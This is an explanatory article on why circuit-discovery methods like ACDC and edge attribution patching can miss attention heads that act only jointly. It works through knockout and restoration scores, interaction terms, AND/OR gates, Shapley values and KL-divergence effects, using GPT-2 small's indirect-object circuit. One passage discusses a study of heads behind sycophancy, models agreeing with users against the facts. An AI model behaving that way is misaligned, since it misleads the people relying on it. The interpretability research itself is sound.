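# Why ACDC and edge attribution patching can miss attention heads that matter only jointly

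## Attention heads, circuits and activation patching

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations of a neural network's internal components explain what the network does. Researchers studying transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, often look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of the model's components, together with the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers found the first circuits through long series of manual experiments. Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC) and edge attribution patching (EAP) now automate the search. Both methods assess a model's connections one by one, so they can discard an attention head, a component that carries information from word to word, even when the behaviour depends on that head in combination with others.

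### The residual stream and the graph

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds one vector for each position in the sequence, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to that vector. After the last layer, the model uses the vector to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and through which all layers exchange information.

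Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. Every component reads a linear projection of the stream and adds its output back. An MLP works on one position at a time, so only the heads move information between positions. At position $i$, a head computes a query vector from the stream and compares it with key vectors from that position and earlier ones. This gives attention weights $A_{ij}$, which sum to one and determine how much the head draws from each position $j$. The value vectors $v_j$ contain the information it moves. The head multiplies their weighted sum, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at $i$.

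Circuit researchers have studied GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, more than any other model. It has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. Researchers usually label a head by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

Because every component only adds to the stream, the input to a component $v$ is a plain sum of the outputs $z_u$ of everything before it:

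$$\text{input}(v) = \sum_u z_u .$$

Each term of that sum is an edge from $u$ to $v$, even if ten layers separate them. This makes the model a directed graph with components as nodes, and a circuit is a subgraph of it. The terms of the sum are not perfectly independent, because a normalisation step rescales the whole sum before $v$ uses it.

The usual graph of GPT-2 small has 158 nodes: the 144 heads, the 12 MLPs, the input and the output (*Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits*, 2025). *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the number of edges as 32,491. There are more edges than pairs of nodes because a head's query, key and value count as separate inputs, so each earlier node has three edges to that head. Of the total, 31,320 edges run into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output. The edges into heads include 28,512 from other heads, a figure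 that *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) also gives. A finer graph, with separate nodes for every token position, has nearly 600,000 edges on short sentences, according to *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025).

### One patch on one prompt

The standard test case for circuit methods is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built such sentences from 15 templates and found that GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

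Activation patching asks which components are responsible. It needs a pair of prompts: a clean one that shows the behaviour and a corrupted one, matched to it token for token, in which some change alters the answer. Hanna and colleagues corrupt the IOI sentence by turning the second "John" into a third name such as "Sally". Neither of the first two names is now a repeat, and the model finds "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. To test head 9.9 with this pair, a researcher takes four steps:

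1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of head 9.9 at every position.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logits of "Mary" and "John".
3. Run the clean prompt again, but at layer 9 put the saved output in place of the one head 9.9 has just produced. Everything later in the model runs as usual on the altered stream.
4. Compare the logits from the second and third steps.

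If "Mary" led "John" by 3.5 logits in the unpatched run and by 2.5 in the patched one (invented numbers), patching head 9.9 reduced the lead by 1.0 logit. That reduction includes the change in what the head itself adds to the final logits, plus the effect of any changes in later heads and MLPs, which receive the altered residual stream.

Patching can also copy activations from a clean run into a corrupted one. This gives a restoration score, while copying from a corrupted run into a clean one gives a knockout score. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two are not symmetric.

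A patch can also target a single edge, from a head $u$ to a later component $v$. The researcher replaces the head's output only in the input to $v$, which becomes $\text{input}(v) - z_u + z'_u$, where $z'_u$ is the output of $u$ on the corrupted prompt. All other later components still get $z_u$ directly. ACDC performs these edge patches, and EAP estimates their effects.

The choice of corrupted prompt limits what any patch can find. A head whose output is identical on both prompts scores zero, whatever it contributes, because the patch replaces its output with the same vector. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda pair a prompt about Angela Merkel as leader of Germany with one about Joe Biden and America. Patching between them finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that establish that the answer is a country, because the model needs those equally for both prompts.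 For the IOI sentence, they list many corruptions, from swapping the roles of the two names to replacing every name, and each traces a different property.

### Two metrics

A patch changes tens of thousands of logits at once, so researchers need a rule for reducing the change to one number. The first usual choice is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 examples. As softmax exponentiates logits, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale the measure for patches into a corrupted run:

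$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

which gives 0 if the patch achieves nothing and 1 if it restores the clean performance in full.

The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's entire output distribution before and after the patch:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}}) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t)\, \log \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P_{\text{patched}}(t)},$$

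where $t$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

These metrics can give different results for the same head. A patch that lowers the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount leaves the logit difference unchanged, but it shifts probability to other words, which raises the KL divergence. The KL divergence is never negative, so heads that help the model and heads that hurt it both get positive scores. This is useful when harmful heads would otherwise cancel helpful ones in the total, but the measure also picks up changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when metrics conflict. However, they point out that a patch that only damages the model can appear to improve the logit difference by lowering the logit of a wrong answer that the corrupted prompt had made likely.

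### What goes in place of a disabled activation

To disable, or ablate, a head, a researcher replaces its output with another value. Zero is the simplest choice, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a constant background, which zero also removes.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation instead, replacing the output with its average over a set of reference sentences. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would still carry the information that some name occurs twice, which is half of what the model needs. They therefore averaged over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a name appears at a given position, but not which name it is or whether it is a repeat.

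The third option, also called resample ablation or an interchange intervention, is to use the value from a corrupted prompt, as in the patch above. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), who introduced ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer this option, following an argument that zeros and means push a model too far from any activation it would really produce. But in their own tests on two tiny transformers that implement known programs, ACDC did poorly with corrupted values and recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

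The choice of replacement values can change a circuit's score. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues with the rest of the model disabled. They measured how much of the full model's logit difference survived, on a scale where 1 is the full model and 0 is an empty circuit. The circuit scored 0.956 with mean ablation and 0.644 with values from three-name prompts.

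### The IOI circuit

That circuit has 26 heads and is the running example in most of the literature on ACDC and EAP. Wang and colleagues found it by working backwards from the output, patching only chosen paths through the model. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input. They did not intervene on the MLPs. When all heads outside the circuit are mean-ablated, the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference.

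| Class | Heads | Where they act | Where they mainly attend | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | record at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, and less sharply 0.10 | second "John" | first "John" | signal the repeat and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, and less sharply 5.8, 5.9 | second "John" | "went" | give the same signal by another route |
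| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | final "to" | varies | take over when the name movers are disabled |

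The heads work in sequence. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads match the name directly with its first occurrence. Induction heads detect the repetition indirectly. A previous-token head has written at "went" that the preceding token was "John", and an induction head at the second "John" uses that information to find the match. Duplicate-token and induction heads both write the position of the first "John" into the stream. S-inhibition heads (the "S" stands for subject) copy this information to the final "to", where it enters the queries of the name movers. A name mover copies whichever name it attends to. The S-inhibition signal reduces its attention to "John", so it attends mainly to "Mary". Wang and colleagues suggest that the two negative name movers may hedge the prediction, which would reduce the model's loss when it is wrong.

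"Interpretability in the Wild" tested the name mover heads in two ways besides patching. It measured their attention to the correct name, which averaged 0.59. It also multiplied name vectors by the heads' weight matrices to see whether the same name came out. For all three heads, that name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

### What the automated methods use

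ACDC and EAP use no such checks. Both are activation-based, meaning they rely on how the output responds to changed activations, a response that ACDC measures and EAP estimates. ACDC tries replacing each edge's activation with a corrupted one and drops the edge if the replacement raises the KL divergence by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining edges form a subgraph. EAP scores every edge with a gradient-based estimate of how patching it would change the metric, and researchers then assemble a circuit from high-scoring edges.

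On the IOI task, scoring heads individually can miss some of the circuit's heads. Zhang and Nanda restored one head at a time over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across heads. When they corrupted the prompts by changing the second "John" to "Mary" and measured logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. The other two name movers may have had effects too small to meet the cut-off.

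In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of sets of heads in GPT-2 small with those from a second IOI prompt and checked whether the model's answer followed the second prompt. No single head or pair among the model's 144 heads passed a 90% success rate, but a set of three did. They counted only whether the answer switched, so a head that moves the logits part of the way can fail this test.

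Each single-head score is measured with the other 143 heads either all processing the clean prompt or all processing the corrupted one. A head that scores near zero in that state might still matter when the state of the other heads changes.

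## What a single-head score measures

A head's knockout score and restoration score can disagree, because all the other heads work during the knockout test and none of them work during the restoration test. Game theorists faced the same problem in dividing a team's earnings among its members, since each member's contribution depends on who else is on the team. Neural network researchers have borrowed the game theorists' notation.

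### Performance as a function of the working heads

Let $N$ be the set of heads under study and $S$ any subset of it. Write $v(S)$ for the model's performance, for instance its average logit difference, when the heads in $S$ work and a researcher has disabled the rest of $N$. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) defines $v$ in this way for the inputs of a network, keeping the pixels or words in $S$ and masking all others with a baseline value. The two scores of head $i$ are then

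$$K_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) \quad \text{(knockout)}, \qquad R_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing) \quad \text{(restoration)}.$$

Heimersheim and Nanda write that a knockout tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and a restoration tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. An activation can pass either test and fail the other.

The function $v$ depends on both the model and how the researcher disables a head. Zhang and Nanda searched GPT-2 small for the heads that help it continue "The war lasted from year 1745 to 17" with a number above 45. Over 300 prompts, they corrupted the input either by adding random noise to the embeddings or by swapping tokens for similar ones. The heads they found with the two methods were mostly different, with only 7.10 and 9.1 in common.

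The notation also simplifies real restoration patches, because $v$ treats every head as either on or off, while a saved activation also reflects the clean inputs from which the component computed it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into the answer. Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer, because its saved activation already includes the head's contribution, but restoring only the head has no effect while the embedding of "Peace" is still corrupted. Heads in the same layer cannot pass information to one another, so $v$ describes their patches exactly. The examples that follow assume heads in the same layer.

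### Interaction terms

One can write any $v$ as a sum of terms, with one term for each group of heads. The recursion in *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) starts from single heads, where $m(\{i\}) = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$. For a pair it subtracts what the two heads already achieve separately:

$$m(\{i,j\}) = v(\{i,j\}) - m(\{i\}) - m(\{j\}) - v(\varnothing).$$

In general, $m(T)$ is the part of $v(T)$ that remains after subtracting the terms of all smaller groups inside $T$. Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) gives them in closed form, together with the sum that recovers $v$:

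$$m(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S), \qquad v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T).$$

Each term represents a group of heads that has an effect only when all its heads are present. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) formalizes this with a function that rises by $c$ only if every member of $T$ is present. For that function, $m(T) = c$ and the terms for all other groups are zero. The expansion therefore expresses any dependence among heads as a sum of these all-or-nothing terms, some of which are negative.

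Substituting the sum into the two scores shows how they differ. For a restoration, only $m(\{i\})$ remains after $v(\varnothing)$ cancels. For a knockout, every group without $i$ appears in both $v(N)$ and $v(N \setminus \{i\})$ and cancels, which leaves every group that contains $i$:

$$R_i = m(\{i\}), \qquad K_i = \sum_{T \ni i} m(T).$$

With three heads A, B and C, the knockout score of A is $m(\{A\}) + m(\{A,B\}) + m(\{A,C\}) + m(\{A,B,C\})$. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this sum has $2^{143}$ terms, about $10^{43}$. A restoration score of zero gives no information about any group, and a knockout score of zero can mean either that all of the head's terms are zero or that positive and negative terms cancel.

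A polynomial in *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) connects the two scores. It collects the terms of a head by group size:

$$g_i(t) = \sum_{T \ni i} m(T)\, t^{|T|-1}.$$

At $t = 0$ only the term for the head alone is left, so $g_i(0) = R_i$. At $t = 1$ all terms count fully, so $g_i(1) = K_i$. The two standard tests measure only these two values. For $t$ between 0 and 1, $g_i(t)$ is the average effect of switching head $i$ on when each other head is independently on with probability $t$.

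### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits in terms of three types of gate. Each gate consists of a receiver and the components it reads from, called senders. In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if all senders work. In an OR gate, one working sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes its own amount.

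They build all three from a one-layer transformer whose residual stream is a single number. Each of two heads adds 1 to that number, and disabling a head sets its output to zero. A function of the sum $x$ then gives the output. ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, is enough for every gate:

- AND: $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$, which is 1 for $x = 2$ and 0 for $x = 1$ or $x = 0$.
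- OR: $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which is 1 for $x = 2$ or $x = 1$ and 0 for $x = 0$.
- ADDER: $\text{ReLU}(x)$. Chen and colleagues raise the second head's output to 1.5 here, so the total is 2.5 and falls to 1.5 or 1 when one head is off.

The table gives the scores for two heads, A and B. Each gate has a total effect of 1. The ADDER gate, included for comparison, has two equal heads.

| Gate | Knockout of A, of B | Restoration of A, of B | Effect of both together | $m(\{A\})$, $m(\{B\})$ | $m(\{A,B\})$ |
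|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1 | ½, ½ | 0 |

Chen and colleagues state the general result in Corollary 1. Knockouts and restorations both recover complete ADDER gates, but of the two, only knockouts recover complete AND gates and only restorations recover complete OR gates. Heimersheim and Nanda made the same point about AND and OR gates a year earlier.

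Knockouts detect an AND pair, two heads that produce an effect only together. Disabling either head destroys the whole effect, so each gets the highest possible score. Restoring one head at a time misses the pair because neither head has an effect alone. ACDC and EAP, in their usual form, rely on knockouts, and Chen and colleagues note that most circuit discovery does the same. With these methods, even accurate scores miss an OR pair, because either head can replace the other.

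A more careful score of the same type would not solve this. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove it with a small example. Let $q$ be 1 when a primary head works and 0 when it is disabled, and let $a$ do the same for a backup head. The model adds to its logits the vector

$$\left[\, q + (1 - q)\,a \,\right] w,$$

where $w$ is some fixed change in the logits. With $q = 1$ the bracket equals 1 whatever $a$ is. Disabling the backup changes nothing, and the derivative with respect to $a$ is also zero. A head that has no connection to the output can have the same activation, the same derivative and the same knockout effect. Any score computed from those three quantities in the intact model must therefore treat the two heads alike. Once the researcher disables the primary head, the backup carries all of $w$ and the unconnected head still carries none.

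Real substitutes are usually imperfect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components made up for about 70% of what a disabled component had contributed. If we set the primary head's contribution to 1, $v$ is 1 whenever the primary head works, 0.7 when only the backup works, and 0 when neither does. The primary head then has a knockout score of 0.3, which a researcher would probably notice, but the backup still scores 0.

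Gaps between the two scores also appear in trained models. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) tested the heads of TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, on a multiplication task. Restoring Head 0 or Head 1 moved the output by at most about 0.2 standard deviations, while disabling either head, at roughly the same depth in the network, moved it by only about 0.015. We would expect this gap if the heads have partial substitutes, but part of it may come from the difference between undoing a corruption and disabling a head.

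### Heads that score zero both ways

Running both tests finds every head in the table above, but can miss heads in more complicated arrangements. Suppose there are three heads, A, B and C, and the output is 1 if at least two of them work and 0 otherwise. Disabling one head leaves two working, so the output stays at 1. Restoring one head when all three are disabled leaves only one working, so the output stays at 0. All six scores are therefore zero, although the three heads together account for the entire behaviour.

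The interaction term is 0 for each single head and 1 for each of the three pairs. For all three heads together it is $1 - 3 = -2$, because the terms must total 1 and the pairs already add up to 3. Each head belongs to two pairs and the triple, so its knockout score is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$. Its curve, $g(t) = 2t - 2t^2$, is zero at both ends and reaches ½ at $t = ½$, when each of the other heads works half the time.

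The output might instead need A together with either B or C. Head A has a knockout score of 1, so a knockout finds it. B has a knockout score of 0 because C replaces it, and a restoration score of 0 because A is off. The same holds for C, with B as the replacement. A circuit could easily have this form if it needs two different pieces of information and has two sources for one of them. Corollary 1 does not cover this case because Chen and colleagues assume that a gate's receiver connects directly to the output, and here the OR gate of B and C feeds an AND gate.

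Either test finds B if the researcher first changes the state of another head. Knocking out B lowers the output from 1 to 0 if C is already disabled, and restoring B raises it from 0 to 1 if A is already restored. Gong and colleagues show that when a researcher disables a set of heads before knocking out another head, the change in that head's effect equals the sum of the interactions, of every order, that link it to the disabled set. In this example, disabling C removes the negative three-head term from B's score and leaves $m(\{A,B\}) = 1$.

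The Shapley value avoids having to choose one state. Imagine switching on all the heads one at a time in a random order and recording how much performance changes when each head joins. A head's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In the two-of-three case, the head that joins second raises the output from 0 to 1, and each head comes second in a third of the orders. All three therefore have a value of 1/3. *Beyond Shapley Values* gives an equivalent rule, under which each interaction term is split equally among the members of its group:

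$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}.$$

In the two-of-three case, the rule gives each head ½ + ½ − ⅔ = ⅓. When A is needed with either B or C, it gives ⅔ to A and ⅙ each to B and C. The Shapley value is also the area under $g_i(t)$ between 0 and 1, so it includes the states that the two ordinary tests don't cover.

If no head ever lowers performance, a head with a Shapley value of zero makes no difference in any combination, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero. A head that sometimes lowers performance can matter and still have a value of zero. For example, its value is zero if it adds ½ when it works alone and subtracts ½ when one particular other head is working.

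A Shapley value also does not show how heads depend on each other. Each head in a pair gets ½ whether the pair is an AND, an OR, or an equal ADDER. Computing Shapley values exactly requires $v$ for every subset of heads, and 144 heads have $2^{144}$ subsets.

### Two meanings of synergy

Joint effects are often described as "synergy", but the meaning of the word depends on the baseline from which effects are measured. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, defines synergy as the effect of disabling two groups of components together minus the sum of their separate effects. It treats a positive difference as coupling and a negative one as redundancy. In the gate table, this definition gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the OR pair, whose heads can replace each other, and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the AND pair, whose heads need each other. It therefore classifies the OR pair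 as synergistic and the AND pair as redundant.

The reversal is general. For two heads $i$ and $j$ in a larger set,

$$\left[ v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i,j\}) \right] - K_i - K_j = -\sum_{T \supseteq \{i,j\}} m(T).$$

If $N$ contains only the two heads, the right-hand side is $-m(\{i,j\})$. Gong and colleagues use the intact model as the baseline for their interaction terms, so their pair terms have the opposite sign to $m$. On the IOI task, they found that disabling the three name movers and the eight backup name movers together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Such an excess is characteristic of an OR gate, and these heads are known to substitute for one another.

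It is safer to reserve "synergy" for heads that contribute more together than the sum of what each contributes alone, starting with them disabled. Under this definition, AND pairs are synergistic and OR pairs are redundant. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza et al., 2026) follows this convention. It also separates synergy from redundancy within a single component by comparing the component's smallest and largest gains over all contexts with its gain alone, which is the restoration score. The smallest gain is the component's unique part. Redundancy is the gain alone minus the smallest gain, and synergy is the largest gain minus the gain alone.

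Even with this convention, a knockout can miss a synergistic head. A head in an AND pair and a head in the two-of-three gate both have a unique part of 0, a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1, but the knockout score is 1 for the AND head and 0 for the head in the two-of-three gate.

The convention also affects how to read published results. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* reports that in AlphaMed-8B, one of the models it tested, disabling attention heads and certain MLP units together had an effect 24% smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The paper interprets this as overlap between the two pathways, but cautions that it is a single unreplicated measurement. However, if the two groups could substitute for each other, the joint effect would be larger than the sum. A smaller effect is consistent with components on the same path, where disabling one already breaks what the other depends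 on. It could also arise if disabling either group left little performance to lose.

Other authors use "synergy" for properties of information. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks heads by information-theoretic synergy, the information that several signals convey jointly but none conveys alone. Disabling heads in that order changed the model's output more than disabling them in random order. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) computes Harsanyi dividends for attention heads from a measure of shared information and interprets large positive pair terms as redundancy. In the expansion of $v$ above, a positive pair term has the opposite meaning, that two heads need each other, because $v$ measures task performance.

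### How the metric creates interactions

Whether two heads interact depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. If each head adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, the heads form an ADDER gate on that scale. On another scale, the same heads can look like substitutes, or as if both are needed.

The clearest case is accuracy, which records only whether the answer is right. Suppose three heads each add 1 to the logit difference and the rest of the model contributes −1.5. The answer is right when the total is above zero, which requires at least two heads. This is the two-of-three gate, so every knockout and restoration score is 0 when measured by accuracy, even though every score is 1 when measured by logit difference.

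*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) found a similar contrast in models that process images and text, where the image can conflict with what the model has learned about the world. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the answer from prior knowledge. Of the examples whose answer flipped when all 21 were disabled, 85.5% did not flip when only one was disabled, whichever head it was. This share varied greatly between models and was only 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Across the models in the study, disabling a single head still lowered the margin of the prior-knowledge answer by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that all-or-nothing metrics, such as whether the answer flips, can also make the opposite mistake and give full credit to the one contributor that happens to push the model over the threshold. Probabilities have a milder version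 of the problem. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

The KL divergence, which ACDC uses, distorts small effects in a predictable way. Suppose an intervention subtracts $\delta_t$ from the logit of each token $t$, and let $p_t$ be the token's probability in the clean run. Gong and colleagues show that, for small shifts,

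$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_t p_t \left(\delta_t - \bar{\delta}\right)^2, \qquad \bar{\delta} = \sum_t p_t\, \delta_t .$$

The divergence has no linear term because it has its minimum, zero, at the clean distribution. Doubling a small shift therefore quadruples the divergence. If disabling either of two heads produces the same small shift in the logits, and the two shifts add, then disabling one head gives a divergence of $k$ and disabling both gives $4k$. The joint effect is twice the sum of the separate effects, even though the heads do not interact in the logits.

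Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 90% and "John" 10%, and two heads each add 0.2 to the logit difference. Disabling one head gives a KL divergence of 0.0019, and disabling both gives 0.0080. This is 2.1 times the sum of the divergences from disabling each head separately, and the ratio would approach 2 if the shifts were smaller.

The two scores also differ. If performance is the negative of the divergence from the clean run, knocking out one of these heads lowers it by $k$, a quarter of the total of $4k$. Restoring one head when both are off raises it by $3k$, three quarters of the total. By the gate table, this pair would pass for partial substitutes. The effect grows with the number of heads. If ten equal heads share a small logit shift, each contributes a tenth of it, but knocking out one head produces only about a hundredth of the divergence that knocking out all ten does.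 A threshold on the KL divergence is therefore more likely to miss heads when many of them share a behaviour.

Two shifts can also point in different directions. If two heads are purely additive and have small effects, their joint divergence divided by the sum of their separate divergences can be anywhere from 0, when equal shifts cancel, to 2, when equal shifts align. A ratio in that range is therefore not evidence that the heads interact in the logits.

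This matters for the results in *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026), which studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users against the facts. Jain et al. disabled pairs of heads in a Gemma-2 model and measured the KL divergence. Disabling heads 22.9 and 22.3 together gave a divergence of 0.032, while their separate divergences summed to 0.018. They classified this pair and two others as synergistic, with ratios of joint to summed divergence between 1.4 and 1.7. All three ratios are below 2, a value that can occur even when the heads' effects simply add.

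They classified heads 22.10 and 22.11 as strongly redundant and described them as backups for each other, because disabling both produced a divergence of 0.004, while the divergences from disabling each separately summed to 0.019. At least one head alone must have produced a divergence of 0.0095 or more, over twice the joint figure, so disabling the second head must have undone much of the damage from disabling the first. If the heads were backups, disabling both would have done more damage than the sum of the separate effects. The numbers fit better with two heads that push the output in opposite directions.

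### Averages over prompts

Researchers usually report a score as an average over many prompts, which can hide a head that matters on each of them. Suppose a head always adds 1 to the logit of whichever name comes first. When "Mary" is the right answer, the head raises the logit difference by 1 on IOI prompts that begin "When Mary and John" and lowers it by 1 on those that begin "When John and Mary". If the two orders are equally common, the head's average knockout score and average restoration score are both 0.

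Averaging can also hide a rare effect. A head that contributes 2 logits on one prompt in a hundred, and nothing on the others, has an average score of 0.02. Gong and colleagues square each effect before averaging, so positive and negative effects cannot cancel, and rare, large effects get more weight. The head in this example gets a mean square of 0.04, the same as a head that contributes 0.2 on every prompt. The KL divergence also prevents cancellation. No way of averaging helps if the model doesn't use the head on any of the prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results apply only to the distribution of prompts used to produce them.

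Averaging can also hide the relation between heads. Suppose two heads form an AND gate on half the prompts and an OR gate on the other half. Each head's knockout and restoration scores both average ½, and the heads' joint effect is 1. These scores match those of an ADDER gate because the interaction terms, +1 and −1, average to 0. A researcher who looks only at the averages would conclude that the two heads contribute independently, even though they interact on every prompt.

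## How attention heads come to depend on one another

Attention heads can interact because later components compute non-linear functions of the residual stream. Later attention heads multiply queries by keys and pass the results through softmax, MLPs apply a non-linear function to each neuron, and normalisation divides the stream by its own size. If all these components were linear, each head would add its own share to the logit difference, and together the heads would form one large ADDER gate. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that later components also compensate for a disabled one. The effect of removing a head can therefore depend on whether a second head is working.

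### Heads that feed other heads

A head's output can become part of a later head's query, key or value, which researchers call composition. Wang and colleagues found all three kinds in the IOI circuit. S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name movers, previous-token heads change the keys of the induction heads, and induction and duplicate-token heads change the values of the S-inhibition heads.

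Take previous-token head 4.11, which records at "went" that "John" came just before, and induction head 5.5, whose query $q$ at the second "John" matches positions with such a record. Leaving normalisation aside, the key at "went" is a sum of a part $k_0$ that does not depend on head 4.11 and a part $k_{\text{prev}}$ that comes from the record. The attention score is then

$$q \cdot k = q \cdot k_0 + q \cdot k_{\text{prev}} .$$

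Suppose the last term, which is the match, raises the score of "went" from 0 to 4, while ten other positions score 0. Softmax then gives "went" a weight of $e^4/(e^4+10) = 0.85$, compared with $1/11 = 0.09$ without the record.

The two heads form an AND gate, because the earlier head's record has no effect unless an induction head reads it, and the induction head finds no match without that record. Composition therefore makes restoration scores small. The later head is an exception, as in the "Nobel Peace" example, because its saved clean output already contains the result of the match.

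In GPT-2 small, these heads can also have small knockout scores, because head 2.2 can stand in for head 4.11, and the duplicate-token heads can stand in for the induction heads. Chen and colleagues found this mixture of AND and OR gates to be typical, with AND gates often connecting paths that have different necessary functions and OR gates usually connecting several paths that have the same function.

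The choice of corrupted prompt can also hide a previous-token head such as 4.11. If the only change is from the second "John" to "Sally", the head's output at the earlier word "went" is the same in both prompts, because a head can attend only to its own position and earlier ones. Patching that output then changes nothing. Wang and colleagues found heads 2.2 and 4.11 using prompts that replaced all the names.

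### How softmax shifts attention

When two heads write the same record, their contributions to the attention score add up, but their effects on the attention weight do not. The table continues the example by showing the weight on "went" when neither, one or both of two heads that contribute equally are working. The ten other positions each have a score of 0.

| Score added by each head | Weight: neither, one, both | Restoration of one head | Knockout of one head |
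|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09, 0.21, 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.09, 0.42, 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.09, 0.85, 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

When the two heads contribute weakly to the attention score, they act somewhat like an AND gate, because the second head adds more attention weight than the first. When they contribute strongly, they act almost like an OR gate, because one head is enough to capture most of the attention. Strong contributions also cause problems for gradient-based estimates such as EAP, because the attention weight then barely responds to small changes in the score.

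Softmax can also make heads substitutes for one another. Attention weights sum to one, so when one token loses weight, others gain it. Suppose a later head attends to three tokens, A, B and C. One earlier head writes at A and another at B, and each raises its token's attention score from 0 to 3 and its value from 0 to 1. Token C's score and value both stay at 0.

- With both earlier heads working, the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the output is 0.98.
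- With the first disabled, the weights are 0.045, 0.91 and 0.045, and the output is 0.91.
- With both disabled, every weight is ⅓ and the output is 0.

Disabling the first head lowers performance by only 0.07, because most of the attention weight on A moves to B, which holds the same information. If the attention weights had stayed fixed, the drop would have been 0.49. A and B act as an OR gate, in which either one is enough, so the first head's knockout score is small.

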